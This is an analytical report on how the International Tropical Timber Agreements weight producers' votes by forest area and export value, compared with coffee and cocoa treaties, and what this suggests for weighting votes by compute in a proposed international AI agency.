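# Weighting producers' votes by what they hold or by what they trade: tropical forests, compute and an international AI agency

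## What does it mean to weight votes by a stock or by a flow?

In weighted voting, the members of an organisation hold different numbers of votes. Shareholders vote this way, and so do governments in the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. Someone has to choose the quantity that sets each member's share. Commodity agreements are treaties between countries that sell a raw material, such as coffee or cocoa, and countries that buy it. They have usually based the sellers' votes on exports. Unusually, the tropical timber agreements also give producing countries votes for their standing forest. Researchers and officials have proposed an international agency to oversee artificial intelligence (AI). If states create one and weight its votes, they will face a similar choice between counting the AI chips a country has and counting those it makes.

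A stock is a quantity that exists at one moment, such as 50 million hectares of forest on 1 January. A flow is a quantity per period, such as 2 million cubic metres of timber exported in a year. The two can move in opposite directions. A country that fells its forest quickly and sells the logs abroad has high exports for a while but less forest every year, while one that closes its forests to loggers keeps the stock and exports no timber.

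The current cocoa treaty's definitions cover both stocks and flows. The *International Cocoa Agreement, 2010, as amended, 2022* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) defines stocks as all the dry cocoa beans that can be identified on 30 September, wherever they are and whoever owns them, and the cocoa year as the twelve months from 1 October. Only trade over such years counts towards votes, so a country gets no votes for the beans it holds in storage.

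An AI chip is a processor designed to do huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time, which is most of the work of training and running an AI system. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres, which supply them with electricity, cooling and network connections. For AI, the stock is installed compute, the total computing power ("compute") of the AI chips in service. The flow is chip output, the computing power of the AI chips made in a year. Suppose a country has a million identical AI chips running on 31 December, and its factories made 200,000 more during the year for customers abroad. Its installed compute is a million chips' worth, and its chip output is 200,000 chips' worth a year. In practice, a new chip can do several times the work of an old one, so both quantities have to be measured in a common unit of performance.

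Installed compute is a stock, even though engineers usually state computing power in operations per second, which sounds like a flow. It is a capacity that exists on a given date whether or not anyone is using it, like a power station's capacity in megawatts.

### How a commodity agreement votes

The Common Fund for Commodities finances work on raw materials. Its founding treaty defines a commodity agreement as one whose parties include producers and consumers "covering the bulk of world trade" in the commodity (FCDO, 1992). Sellers mostly want high prices and buyers want low ones, so the usual voting rules treat them as separate groups.

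The *International Tropical Timber Agreement, 2006* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 2013), the treaty now in force for tropical timber, has two classes of members, producers and consumers. Each class holds 1,000 votes, however many countries belong to it, and a formula divides those votes among the countries in the class. The *International Tropical Timber Agreement, 1983* (1983) had the same arrangement. The cocoa and coffee agreements have it too, with exporting and importing members as the classes.

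Producer and consumer votes are counted separately. Suppose every member votes, and a proposal wins 900 of the 1,000 consumer votes and 480 of the 1,000 producer votes. It fails despite winning 69 per cent of all votes, because an ordinary decision needs more than half of the votes cast in each class. More important decisions on timber need two thirds of the producer votes and 60 per cent of the consumer votes, as well as the support of at least half of the members present in each class.

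As early as 1948, Article 63 of the *Havana Charter for an International Trade Organization*, a treaty that never came into force, required importing countries as a group to have as many votes as exporting countries. The International Sugar Organization's *ISA Agreement* is an exception to counting the two sides' votes separately. Under it, a simple majority is more than half of the votes of all members present and voting, cast by at least half of those members.

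When producers and consumers hold separate blocks of votes, a change to the producers' formula moves votes only among producers. Giving more weight to forests in the timber agreement might shift votes from Papua New Guinea to Brazil, but it could not take any from Japan or the European Union, because the consumers would still have their 1,000 votes.

Cocoa has the plainest formula. Each exporting member gets five basic votes, and the rest follow members' shares of net exports, meaning exports minus imports, averaged over three years. With *n* exporting members, a member's votes are:

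5 + (1,000 − 5*n*) × its share of the class's net exports

With ten exporters, 950 votes remain after the basic votes are allocated. A country with a fifth of the net exports gets 190 of these, which with its 5 basic votes makes 195. No country may have more than 400. The same arithmetic works for hectares of forest or computing power in service, because the formula uses each country's share of the total, whatever the unit.

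Delegates in the timber, cocoa and coffee councils must try for consensus first and vote only if that fails, but the weights matter even when no vote is held. The timber council normally has a quorum only if the members present hold two thirds of the votes in each class, so a few members with many votes can delay business by staying away. A timber member's share of its class's votes also determines its share of the class's assessed contributions, the compulsory payments that fund the organisation's budget.

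### Why exports were the usual measure

Many of these treaties regulated exports. The coffee agreement of 1962, for example, tried to hold prices up by giving each exporting country a quota, and every shipment had to carry a certificate of origin. A country's exports were therefore a fair measure of what it was putting under the organisation's control, and officials were already counting them.

Richard Bilder, the American delegation's lawyer, reports in *The International Coffee Agreement* (1963) that the negotiators accepted voting in proportion to trade as a principle inherited from earlier agreements. He also quotes the international lawyer Stanley Metzger's 1954 explanation of why governments tolerate unequal votes. In Metzger's account, countries with the most at stake expect the most influence, and countries with less at stake accept this if everyone's commitments can be measured in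 money or materials, the treaty tightly limits what a vote can decide, and a dissatisfied member can soon leave. The threat of departures also restrains the large members.

Exports are only one measure of a country's stake, though. Coffee brought in more than two thirds of Colombia's foreign exchange and about half of Brazil's, yet Colombia exported less than half as much coffee as Brazil. Weighting votes by exports accounts for a country's size in the market but not for how badly it would suffer if the market collapsed.

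The negotiators also did not apply the principle strictly. Brazil had almost 40 per cent of world coffee exports and the United States more than half of imports, and smaller countries did not want to join a body that those two could run between them. In Bilder's account, the compromise capped each country at 40 per cent of the votes in its class and divided up to 150 of each class's 1,000 votes equally among its members. Most important decisions needed two thirds of the votes in each class. A country with 40 per cent could still have blocked these alone, so the negotiators added a rule that at least two countries had to vote against a proposal to defeat it.

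Coffee agreements have continued to weight exporting countries' votes by their exports. The *International Coffee Agreement 2022* (UK government, 2024) again gives each exporting member five basic votes. It distributes the remaining votes half by the volume of each country's exports and half by their value, over four years.

### Making, exporting and holding

A country's shares of world production, exports and stocks can differ widely, as they did in coffee. In the 1961–62 season Brazil grew 49 per cent of the world's coffee but accounted for only 36 per cent of exports. More than half of its crop stayed at home, some of it in the enormous stockpiles that Brazil, like Colombia, had built up. A formula based on production would have given Brazil a much stronger claim to votes than the formula based on exports did.

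In tropical timber, a different country leads on each measure. Indonesia produced the most tropical logs in 2024, about 74 million cubic metres, followed by India with 48 million. Papua New Guinea exported the most, 2.5 million cubic metres, although it is not among the six largest producers. These figures come from *Tropical Forest Update* (2025), published by the International Tropical Timber Organization (ITTO), which administers the timber agreement. Russia, Brazil, Canada, the United States and China together have more than half of the world's forest, according to Carbon Brief's *UN report five charts showing how global deforestation is declining*. Of these five, only Brazil lies mainly in the tropics.

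Production and exports differ so much because very little tropical wood crosses a border as logs. The world produced 328 million cubic metres of tropical logs in 2024 and imported 10 million, about 3 per cent. (The production figures are less certain than they look, because Indonesia's is the same for 2023 and 2024 and ITTO treats unchanged figures as tentative.) India, the second-largest producer, is a major importer of logs and uses most of its own plywood, so a count of log exports would leave it out almost entirely. Indonesia is a minor exporter of logs but the largest exporter of tropical plywood. The timber agreement covers logs, sawnwood, veneer and plywood together, which helps a country like Indonesia.

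Counting net exports rather than exports also matters. Malaysia was for decades one of the two dominant exporters of tropical plywood, but in 2024 it exported 0.97 million cubic metres and imported 1.1 million, so its net exports of this one product were negative.

Treaty drafters have more than once made room for countries that have a stake in a commodity but aren't clearly exporters of it. The Havana Charter promised an "appropriate voice" to countries with an interest in a commodity that were neither clearly importers nor clearly exporters, such as those that grow a crop mainly to eat it themselves. Under the cocoa treaty, a grower that imports more cocoa than it exports may choose to be classed as an exporter if its production exceeds its imports or its apparent consumption. The timber agreement goes furthest, because a country in the tropics can qualify as a producer member by having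 tropical forest, even if it has no net exports.

With AI chips, too, the main exporter and the largest holder are different. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips and export nearly all of them. The United States has the largest installed compute and relies on those factories for most of it. A country can also acquire a large installed compute by buying chips without making any, but no country can acquire a rainforest this way.

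The parallel with timber is flawed here because the timber formula combines holdings with a flow of exports, whereas the choice for AI is between holdings and chip production. A chip that an American factory makes for an American data centre adds to chip output but not to exports.

### Why an AI agency might weight its votes

The agency is still a proposal. Most versions would set safety standards for the most capable AI systems and send inspectors to check that developers follow them, roughly as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants. Some would also license the largest training runs, the months of computation that produce a new AI system. The proposals focus on compute because it is physical, so inspectors can find a data centre and count its chips, which they cannot do with an algorithm.

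Only a few states have much for such an agency to inspect. If every state had one vote, a majority with no large data centres or chip factories could write the rules for the minority that had them. That minority might then refuse to join, leaving the agency with very little to oversee. This is the practical case for weighting votes, and the coffee negotiators accepted a similar one.

This case is weaker than the one for coffee, however. Metzger's conditions fit an export quota well, since the quota is a number, the council can do only a few things with it, and a country that dislikes the result can leave. Safety rules for AI would be harder to confine in advance, and the agency would be much less useful if a state with a great deal of compute could leave at short notice. Counting chips would also overlook the stake of states with little compute, which an AI accident or attack could harm as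 much as anyone. Requiring separate majorities from two classes of states would partly address this, because the states with the chips could then pass nothing without the consent of the rest. The states with the chips would still need a way to divide the votes within their own class.

The question is whether those votes should follow installed compute or chip output. On current patterns, installed compute would favour the United States and chip output would favour Taiwan, whose right to a seat in the agency would be disputed.

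## How do the timber agreements turn forests and exports into votes?

Article 10 of the 2006 timber agreement splits the producers' 1,000 votes three ways. Countries share 400 votes equally within their regions (equal votes), 300 according to how much tropical forest they have (forest votes), and 300 according to how much tropical timber they export (export votes). According to an ITTO handbook, conservation had become at least as important to governments as trade by the time they negotiated the first timber agreement.

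### The formula

The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's edition of the treaty first divides the 400 equal votes evenly among three regions: Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean. Each region's producer members then split its 133⅓ votes evenly, so a country's share depends on how many producers in its region have joined. Asia-Pacific has 10 producer members, so each gets 13.3 votes. Latin America and the Caribbean has 13, so each gets 10.3, and Africa has 14, so each starts with 9.5.

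The 300 forest votes follow each member's share of the tropical forest resources of all producer members. The 300 export votes follow the value of each member's net exports of tropical timber, averaged over the latest three years with definitive figures. Outside Africa, which has a rule of its own, a producer's votes are:

400 ÷ (3 × number of producer members in its region) + 300 × its share of the producers' forest + 300 × its share of the producers' net exports

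Suppose a Latin American country has 5 per cent of the producers' forest and 2 per cent of their net exports. It gets 10.3 equal votes, 15 forest votes and 6 export votes, for a total of 31.3, which becomes 31 because the agreement doesn't allow fractional votes.

Almost all of Trinidad and Tobago's votes are equal votes. An annex to the 2006 agreement listed 19 potential producer members in its region and gave it 7 votes, which is 133⅓ divided by 19. Only 13 countries from the region are members today, so Trinidad and Tobago now has 10 votes, an increase unrelated to its forests or exports.

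A country that joins as a producer because of its forest alone gets equal votes and forest votes even if it sells no timber. The treaty uses volume to determine whether a country is a net exporter, but value to allocate export votes. Counting value favours countries that process their wood, since a cubic metre of plywood is usually worth more than a cubic metre of logs.

Countries are rewarded for processing timber only as far as plywood, because furniture doesn't count towards their votes. Vietnam sold $12 billion of wooden furniture to the United States in 2022, according to ITTO (2023), and got no votes for it. That is more than all the producer members together earned from the logs, sawnwood, veneer and plywood that do count. The rule can even work against a furniture-making country, since importing logs reduces its net exports even if it sells them abroad as furniture.

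### What changed between 1983 and 2006

The *International Tropical Timber Agreement, 1983*, which created the organisation, introduced the 400/300/300 split, and the *International Tropical Timber Agreement 1994* (1994) kept it. The 2006 negotiators also kept the split but changed what counts as forest.

The two older treaties counted "productive closed broadleaved forests", as defined by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Closed forests are those where tree crowns cover much of the ground. "Broadleaved" excluded pines and other conifers, and "productive" excluded forest that could not supply timber, for instance because the land was too steep or the law protected it. The 2006 agreement counts natural closed forests and forest plantations in the tropics. It no longer requires natural forests to be productive or broadleaved, so on the treaty's wording a national park earns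 votes on the same terms as a logging concession or a eucalyptus plantation. The forest votes, which used to measure how much timber a country could cut, now come closer to measuring how much forest it has.

The 2006 agreement also made the council recalculate votes every two years rather than every year. It limited the growth of any consumer's votes to 5 per cent from one two-year period to the next, but set no such limit for producers. China, the largest importer, has reached the limit twice in a row, going from 305 votes to 320 and then to 336. Vietnam, a producer, has just seen its votes rise by 54 per cent in a single recalculation.

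The table below shows seven producers' votes under the three treaties and in the council's recent allocations. The figures for 1983, 1994 and 2006 come from annexes that allocated votes among the countries expected to join. Each annex applied the formula to a different list of countries, so small differences mean little.

| | 1983 | 1994 | 2006 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
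| Brazil | 130 | 133 | 157 | 122 | 134 | 133 |
| Indonesia | 139 | 170 | 131 | 93 | 95 | 100 |
| Malaysia | 126 | 139 | 105 | 72 | 61 | 45 |
| Thailand | 19 | 20 | 16 | 52 | 47 | 48 |
| Vietnam | 18 | – | – | 16 | 24 | 37 |
| Philippines | 43 | 25 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| DR Congo (formerly Zaire) | 21 | 23 | 18 | 21 | 21 | 21 |

Malaysia had nearly as many votes as Brazil in 1983 and now has a third as many. The Philippines once had 43 votes and is now barely above its equal share. Brazil has stayed between 122 and 157 votes throughout. The estimates below show that most of Brazil's votes come from its forest, which is so large that its size changes slowly even when people are clearing it.

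### Africa's pooled votes

The Democratic Republic of the Congo has more forest than any producer except Brazil, yet it holds 21 votes, the same as Mali, because all three treaties make an exception for African members. The council calculates each African member's votes by the ordinary formula, then adds them up and divides the total equally among those members. Any votes left over go one at a time to the countries that the ordinary formula ranks highest.

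For 2026–27 the 14 African members have 291 votes in total. Dividing these equally gives each member 20, with 11 left over, so eleven countries have 21 votes and Benin, Liberia and Togo have 20.

The Congolese forest still earns votes, but the whole region shares them. On the estimates below, the country would have at least 35 votes without the exception. With it, the country has 21, and at least 14 go to its neighbours. Another hectare of forest adds as many votes to the African group's total as it would to Brazil's, but the African country that has the forest gets only a fourteenth of them.

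### How many votes come from forest?

The council publishes each member's total votes but not how many come from forest and how many from exports. For example, the report of its October 2025 session lists 133 votes for Brazil (International Tropical Timber Council, 2026). Ten of these are Brazil's equal votes, and the split of the other 123 between forest and exports has to be estimated. The estimates below are this report's, not ITTO's.

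Brazil has about 497 million hectares of forest, the Democratic Republic of the Congo 126 million and Indonesia 92 million, according to FAO's 2020 assessment of the world's forests. The 37 producer members together have about 1,470 million hectares, so each forest vote represents about 4.9 million hectares, nearly the area of Costa Rica.

These areas cover all forest, a broader category than the treaty's closed forests and plantations, so the method needs to be checked against countries that import more tropical timber than they export, which should have only equal votes and forest votes. India, with 72 million hectares of forest, should have 13.3 equal votes and 14.7 forest votes, and its actual total is exactly 28. Mexico should have 23.7 votes and has 24. Venezuela, which exports very little, should have 19.7 and has 20. The fit is close enough to use the method. It also suggests that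 the council's own forest figures are nearly proportional to FAO's totals, and that a net importer gets no export votes rather than a negative number.

Subtracting a country's equal votes and forest votes from its total leaves its export votes. Brazil has about 102 forest votes and 21 export votes, while Indonesia has about 19 forest votes and 68 export votes. The table shows these estimates, then the votes each country would hold if all 600 votes that now depend on forest or exports depended on forest alone or exports alone.

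| Own estimates, 2026–27 | Equal votes | Forest votes | Export votes | Actual total | All 600 on forest | All 600 on exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 10 | 102 | 21 | 133 | 213 | 53 |
| Indonesia | 13 | 19 | 68 | 100 | 51 | 149 |
| DR Congo | 10 | 26 | unknown | 21 (pooled) | 21 (pooled) | 21 or 22 (pooled) |

Brazil would have four times as many votes under a pure forest count as under a pure export count, and Indonesia about a third as many. Brazil's export figure is the least certain of these because it is the remainder from a large subtraction. If Brazil has 95 forest votes rather than 102, it would hold about 66 votes under a pure export count rather than 53, still far fewer than Indonesia.

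Counting only forest or only exports would barely change the Democratic Republic of the Congo's 21 votes, because African votes are pooled and the region's total is similar under either measure. Africa would hold about 283 votes if only forest counted and about 299 if only exports did, since it happens to have roughly a quarter of the producers' forest and a little over a quarter of their net exports. Without pooling, a pure forest count would give the Democratic Republic of the Congo about 61 votes.

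The other two regions have much more at stake. Latin America and the Caribbean now holds 337 votes, and would hold about 462 if only forests counted or about 212 if only exports did. Asia-Pacific now holds 372, and would hold about 255 if only forests counted or about 489 if only exports did. The even split between forests and exports therefore also works as a compromise between the Amazon countries and Southeast Asia's plywood and sawnwood exporters.

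### Why Malaysia's votes fell and Vietnam's rose

Between 2025 and the 2026–27 allocation, Malaysia fell from 61 votes to 45 and Vietnam rose from 24 to 37. Indonesia gained five votes, Papua New Guinea lost three and Brazil lost one. The same 37 producers appear in both allocations, so the votes divided equally among them can't explain these changes. They must come from shifts in trade or revisions to the forest figures.

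Forest figures can't explain these changes. Malaysia lost 16 votes, but all of its forest, about 19 million hectares, is worth only 4. Vietnam gained 13 votes, which would have required about 64 million more hectares of forest, nearly twice the area of the country.

The votes of countries whose allocation depends mostly on forest also suggest that the forest data were not substantially revised. The International Tropical Timber Council (2025) lists the votes for 2023 and for 2024–25, and in all three allocations India has 28 votes, Peru 27, Mexico 24, Colombia 23 and Venezuela 20. A substantial revision would almost certainly have changed at least one of these numbers.

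The remaining explanation is trade, and the trade figures are consistent with it. ITTO's *Elements for the Biennial Review and Assessment of the World Timber Situation* (2024), a draft with provisional figures, shows Malaysia's output of tropical plywood falling by 43 per cent between 2020 and 2023. Malaysia exports 87 per cent of the plywood it makes, so a fall in output is mostly a fall in exports. Some companies moved plywood production to Vietnam and other producer countries to cut costs and avoid American tariffs on Chinese plywood. Vietnam had 16 votes in 2023, exactly the sum of its equal votes and forest votes, so it was apparently not a net exporter on the council's figures. Subtracting its equal and forest votes from its total gives about 8 export votes in 2025 and about 21 now.

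The same draft puts the producers' exports of the four products at about $10.3 billion in 2023 and their imports at $2.4 billion. An export vote therefore represents between $26 million and $34 million a year in net exports, depending on how much of those imports went to countries like India that are net importers. At that rate, Malaysia's 16 votes represent a fall of roughly $420 million to $550 million in its average annual net exports. The conversion is rough because a member's export votes also depend on the other producers' trade.

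The amount of exports needed to earn one vote also changes with the size of the total trade, because the number of export votes stays at 300. World imports of tropical logs hit a new low in 2024, according to ITTO (2025). If the whole trade shrank by half, a country that kept its exports steady would double its export votes.

The data behind these votes are patchy. Maplesden reports in *Elements for the Biennial Review and Assessment of the World Timber Situation*, a presentation accompanying the draft, that 23 of the 37 producers answered the organisation's trade questionnaire in 2023 and only 12 did in 2024. ITTO's statisticians fill the gaps using customs databases, trade journals and their own estimates. A producer's export votes may therefore depend partly on what importers in other countries declared to customs.

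### What a vote costs

A member's votes also help determine how much it pays. Under the 1983 agreement, every member, producer or consumer, paid the same amount per vote. Under the 2006 agreement, producers pay half of the basic administrative costs, such as salaries and travel, and a fifth of the core operational costs, such as publications and market studies. Consumers pay the rest.

The International Tropical Timber Council's *Approved Administrative Budget for the 2026 and 2027 Financial Biennium* (2025) sets the producers' contributions for 2026 at $3,316,347, or about $3,316 a vote, before rebates for members who paid early. Brazil's 133 votes cost it about $441,000, including about $337,000 for its forest votes. It would pay about $175,000 if votes were based on exports alone, and about $707,000 if they were based on forests alone. Malaysia's loss of 16 votes saves it about $53,000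 a year.

So forest does raise a country's bill, but only by about $680 a year per million hectares, which is too little to make any government clear land. The arrangement is still odd for an organisation that wants to encourage conservation, because a country that protects its forest and exports nothing has to pay the charge out of other income.

Africa's pooling of votes reduces the Democratic Republic of the Congo's contribution as well as its votes. The country owes about $70,000 for its 21 votes, but would owe at least $117,000 under the ordinary formula. Its smaller neighbours pay the difference, and in exchange they get votes that they would not have received for their own forests and exports.

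### What happens when producers don't pay

Many producers don't pay what they owe. By mid-September 2025, producers had paid $1.05 million of the $3.28 million they owed for the year, or 32 per cent, while consumers had paid 90 per cent of theirs. Producers owed another $9.8 million from earlier years. Sheam Satkuru, ITTO's executive director, told the International Tropical Timber Council in October that only one of the organization's 14 African members was up to date. She suggested that a decline in project funding might be one reason some producers had lost interest. Brazil's delegate said that the lack of projects made it harder to justify paying.

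Contributions are due on 1 January. A member that hasn't paid in full seven months later loses its votes until it does, unless the council decides otherwise by the larger majorities required for important decisions. After two years of not paying in full, it also can't propose projects for funding. Suspension doesn't change a member's contribution, because under the treaty contributions are calculated as if no votes were suspended.

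The council then has to redistribute the suspended votes among the remaining producers, again by the Article 10 formula. This can change the balance far more than any revision of forest or trade figures. When members voted in 2024 on extending the agreement to December 2029, only 19 of the 37 producers could take part, according to the International Tropical Timber Council's *Report of the Preparatory Working Group* (2024). Those 19 shared all 1,000 votes, an average of about 53 each instead of 27. Sixteen of them, with 799 votes, voted in favour. The other three, with 201 votes, didn't vote, and nobody voted against.

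When votes are redistributed, each region keeps its 133⅓ equal votes, however few of its members are in good standing. Read literally, the treaty would give all of Africa's equal votes to a single country, possibly Togo, if it were the only one in the region with voting rights. Those votes alone would at least match Brazil's current total, and the country would also have any votes earned by its own forests and exports.

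### How much the votes matter

The council usually decides by consensus, without counting votes. No member, including Malaysia, commented when it approved the allocation of votes for 2026–27.

No single producer could block a decision either, even under a formula that suited it perfectly. The most important decisions need two thirds of the producer votes cast, so if everyone votes, it takes 334 votes to block one. Brazil would have only 213 under a pure forest count, and Indonesia 149 under a pure export count. Latin America and the Caribbean can just reach 334 if all its members vote together, though it couldn't in 2023, when it had 325 votes. Asia-Pacific can reach 334 easily, but Africa can't. Amending the treaty is harder, because producers with at least 75 per cent of the class's votes must accept the change. Brazil, Indonesia and Thailand together have 281 votes, enough to block an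 amendment.

The votes come up most often in questions about the quorum. In October 2025, in Panama City, too few producers came to meet the usual two-thirds requirement. From the third day of a session, the treaty requires only a simple majority, and the council reached that majority by counting members who had authorised someone else to vote for them.

Ten absent producers, among them Angola, Ghana and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, had authorised Panama to vote on their behalf. The formula gives Panama 13 votes. If the others' votes counted at their full listed value, Panama could have cast 205, compared with Brazil's 134.

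## Why do the timber agreements count forests, and who wants that changed?

The 1983 timber agreement gave forests 300 of the producers' 1,000 votes without explaining why. Exports were a less obvious measure for timber than for coffee, because the timber agreement set no export quotas. It also had aims beyond trade. One of them, according to the history in Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *3rd Round of the UN Conference* (2005), was to encourage governments to conserve tropical forests and use them sustainably. (The Bulletin is a reporting service that covers UN environmental talks.)

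Conservation can't be the whole explanation, though, because the treaty counted only "productive" forest, which could supply timber. A formula meant to encourage conservation is unlikely to have left out protected forests. The forest votes look more like votes for future trade, since a country's productive forest indicated how much timber it might be able to sell later, beyond what it was exporting in 1983.

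### Who gained from what in 1983

Bargaining may explain more. The annex to the 1983 agreement gives only each country's total, but the totals show roughly where the votes came from. Every Asian producer had the same number of equal votes, which can't have been more than about 18 because Vietnam had only 18 votes altogether. Malaysia had 126, so at least 108 came from its forests and exports. Its forest is small, worth only 4 votes today, so exports must have brought it about 100.

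Brazil, by contrast, has about a third of the producers' forest today, and if its share was similar in 1983, forest accounted for about 100 of its 130 votes. Indonesia, with 139 votes, had both a large forest and large exports. Most of the Philippines' 43 votes probably came from exports, while Thailand and Vietnam relied mainly on their equal votes. Zaire had to share the votes from its huge forest with the rest of Africa.

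The mixed formula put Indonesia, Brazil and Malaysia within 13 votes of one another. If the 600 votes that depended on forests or exports had all been allocated by exports, Malaysia would have had more than 200 and Brazil perhaps 50, whereas allocating them all by forests would have given Brazil more than 200 and Malaysia about 30. Neither country had much reason to join an organisation in which the other had several times its votes, and the smaller coffee exporters had had a similar worry about Brazil. This explanation is an inference from the numbers, and the negotiators may have had other reasons for mixing the two measures.

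### Do export votes reward logging?

Environmentalists have objected that a government that sells more timber gets a bigger say in the organisation that is supposed to look after the forests.

To test this, the table applies the formula's rates to a small producer outside Africa. An export vote requires roughly $30 million a year in net exports, and a forest vote about 4.9 million hectares. For illustration, the first two rows assume $1,000 of timber per hectare.

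| What the country does | Export votes | Forest votes |
|---|---|---|
| Clears 100,000 hectares and sells the timber abroad for $100 million, once | About +1, for two or four years | −0.02, permanently |
| Logs the same area without clearing it and earns the same | About +1, for two or four years | 0 |
| Clears 1 million hectares for cattle and exports no timber | 0 | −0.2, permanently |
| Exports an extra $300 million of timber every year | About +10, while it lasts | 0 |

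In the first row, the sale raises the country's three-year average by $33 million, enough for about one vote. The council recalculates votes every two years, so the year of the sale counts in one or two allocations. Clearing the forest permanently reduces the country's total by a fiftieth of a vote. That loss would take about a century to offset the votes gained from the sale, or about two centuries if the sale counts in two allocations.

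Large forest countries lose even fewer votes per hectare cleared, because their clearing also shrinks the total used to calculate every country's share. Brazil would have to clear about 7.4 million hectares, nearly the area of Panama, to lose one vote. In Africa, the pooling rule gives each country only a fourteenth of any gain or loss in votes from its own logging.

So the critics are right about the direction of the formula, since it rewards exporting far more than it penalizes clearing. However, the reward applies only to timber exports, and most of what destroys or thins forests falls outside that category. A country gets no votes for clearing land for farms or for cutting wood that its own people use. The second row of the table is arguably more troubling than the first, because a government can sell the best trees from a forest without losing any forest votes, as long as enough of the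 canopy remains for the forest to count as closed.

The critics had a stronger case before 2006. National parks now count in full, but under the older treaties' wording only productive forest counted, so a government that turned a logging area into a park would have lost that forest's votes as well as its exports.

Still, it is hard to believe that any government has ever cut down a forest for the votes, because the money from the timber is a much better reason to log. In the first row, $100 million of timber adds one vote in a council that almost never votes, and the country then has to pay about $3,300 a year for that vote.

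The criticism is stronger as a complaint about who gets a say. Votes based on exports give countries influence while they are depleting their forests and take it away once the timber is gone. The Philippines was a leading log exporter until it had cut most of its accessible forest, and its votes fell from 43 in 1983 to 14 in the 2006 annex. Giving it 43 votes was reasonable if the aim was to give a say to the countries whose decisions mattered most for the forests, but perverse if the aim was to reward good management.

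### Redefining forest in 2005 and 2006

Governments were already arguing in 1993 over whether the treaty was about timber or forests. Raghavan (1993), in *Tropical Timber Negotiations to Resume in June*, reported that Canada would not accept an agreement "based on a single value, timber". The producers insisted that it could only be a commodity agreement.

Each side's position served its own interests. The producers wanted the treaty to cover timber from all forests, including Canada's. Canada opposed this. Along with other consumers, it argued that a treaty that broad would also have to cover everything else forests provide and set clear obligations for the producers. The 1994 agreement stayed with tropical timber.

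Negotiating the next treaty took four rounds, from July 2004 to January 2006. *ITTA, 1994 Renegotiation Highlights* (Alvarenga de Oliveira, Davenport and colleagues, 2005) describes an exchange on 30 June 2005 about which forests should count towards votes. Switzerland, Côte d'Ivoire and New Zealand wanted to delete "broadleaved" to match the treaty's definition of tropical timber, which was about to include conifers. The European Community, supported by Venezuela, wanted to add plantations, arguing that they would become more important. Switzerland and Mexico pointed out that some plantations grow only fuelwood.

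ITTO's secretariat said that adding plantations would not affect most members' votes, and that statistics existed only for natural closed forests and plantations. The final definition covers exactly those two categories, so the available data seem to have strongly influenced what the treaty counts. Switzerland pointed out that the secretariat needed a definition simple enough to use in calculations.

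The subject came up again in the last round, where Egypt stressed the importance of including plantations, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *4th Round of the UN Conference* (2006). India added that a commodity agreement should focus on forest products, not types of forest.

India's remark probably supported Egypt, although it sounds like an argument against counting forests at all. If the treaty is about timber, it shouldn't matter whether a plank comes from a plantation or a rainforest. India also had little reason to attack the forest votes, which make up more than half of India's votes today. Egypt was a consumer member, so its votes didn't depend on how forests were counted.

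The argument for counting plantations makes sense if the forest votes stand for future timber supply, but much less sense if they are meant to encourage conservation. Under the 2006 definition, a country can clear a natural forest, sell the timber, plant eucalyptus and keep all its forest votes. The definition therefore removes even the tiny penalty shown in the first row of the table.

Delegates agreed to use FAO's figures for forest area, so the timber council did not have to judge its members' claims. They also specified that the forests must lie between the Tropics of Cancer and Capricorn, which, read strictly, excludes the forests of northern India and northern Mexico. But both countries' current votes match an estimate that includes all of their forest, so the council seems to use national totals.

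A country's forests also determine whether it counts as a producer. In 2005, Suriname and Switzerland proposed requiring producers to be net exporters as well as to have tropical forest. India and Venezuela objected. India was a net importer, so the change would have made it a consumer member. India, Indonesia and the Philippines argued that a new definition should not change any member's status, and the proposal failed. The United States remarked that the only disadvantage of becoming a consumer was having to pay more.

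None of this affected the split between equal, forest and export votes. On the consumers' side, some delegates feared that the growing European Community could block decisions by itself. That fear led to the 5 per cent limit on increases in a consumer's votes.

### What members want from the next treaty

The 2006 agreement expires on 6 December 2029. To prepare for its replacement, ITTO hired two consultants in 2024, Alexander Knapp and Siti Syaliza Mustapha. Their paper, which the International Tropical Timber Council published with its working group's report, wrongly describes the allocation of votes as resting on "a single variable". Article 10 counts forests as well as exports, and most of Brazil's votes come from the forests that the paper says the organisation should recognise. The criticism is fairer if it means that the allocation ignores carbon, wildlife and the people who live in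 the forests.

The paper urges the organisation to value standing forests as well as "asset flows", meaning production and trade. It estimates that a hectare of sustainably managed forest provides an average of $1,978 a year in benefits other than commercial timber, such as clean air, carbon storage and flood protection. The estimate is shaky because its nine components add up to $2,038 and the average given for tourism is below the bottom of its range. The estimate also measures a yearly flow of benefits, though the paper presents it as a way of valuing forests as natural capital.

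The paper deliberately leaves the details of vote allocation for later, but those details would decide whether the valuation mattered. If the council kept separate forest and export votes and valued every hectare at $1,978, the votes would stay the same, because Brazil would have the same share of the dollars as it has of the hectares. If it instead added the forest benefits to the exports and allocated 600 votes by the total, Brazil would have about 213 votes instead of 133. Exports would hardly count, because the producers' 1,470 million hectares would be worth about $2.9 trillion a year, some 280 times their timber exports.

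A third option would be to count a hectare of natural forest for more than a hectare of plantation. In a survey that the paper quotes, one member noted that the two differ greatly in their value for wildlife and carbon, but that trade and production statistics don't readily distinguish them. Figures on forest area can, as ITTO's secretariat had said in 2005, so such a formula would be feasible. It would also restore some penalty for replacing natural forest with plantations.

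Not all members are asking for this. When a separate survey asked members which forestry issue mattered most to them, 41 per cent chose legal and sustainable supply chains, twice as many as chose restoring landscapes. But one member argued that votes should take account of what producers' forests do for the climate, and several wanted to abolish the distinction between producers and consumers.

The International Tropical Timber Council focused on that distinction when it discussed votes in Panama City in October 2025. According to its official report, the EU thought that separate classes imply a conflict of interests that may no longer exist. The United Kingdom tentatively supported a single class or a hybrid, and New Zealand was open to a change. Japan and Malaysia defended the present structure. Panama initially wanted to keep it too, although its delegates said the country imports three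 times as much wood as it produces, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *61st Session of the International Tropical Timber Council* (2025).

Canada asked about a proposal to separate membership classes from votes and contributions. According to the official report, Satkuru, the executive director, replied that the working group preparing the negotiations had not fully endorsed the idea, but according to the Bulletin, she said the group had reached a consensus against it.

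She also said that most members with large forests or large voluntary contributions want their votes to reflect this. Counting forests more heavily would help Brazil, while counting voluntary contributions, which currently earn no votes, would help donors such as Japan, which pledged about $715,000 that week.

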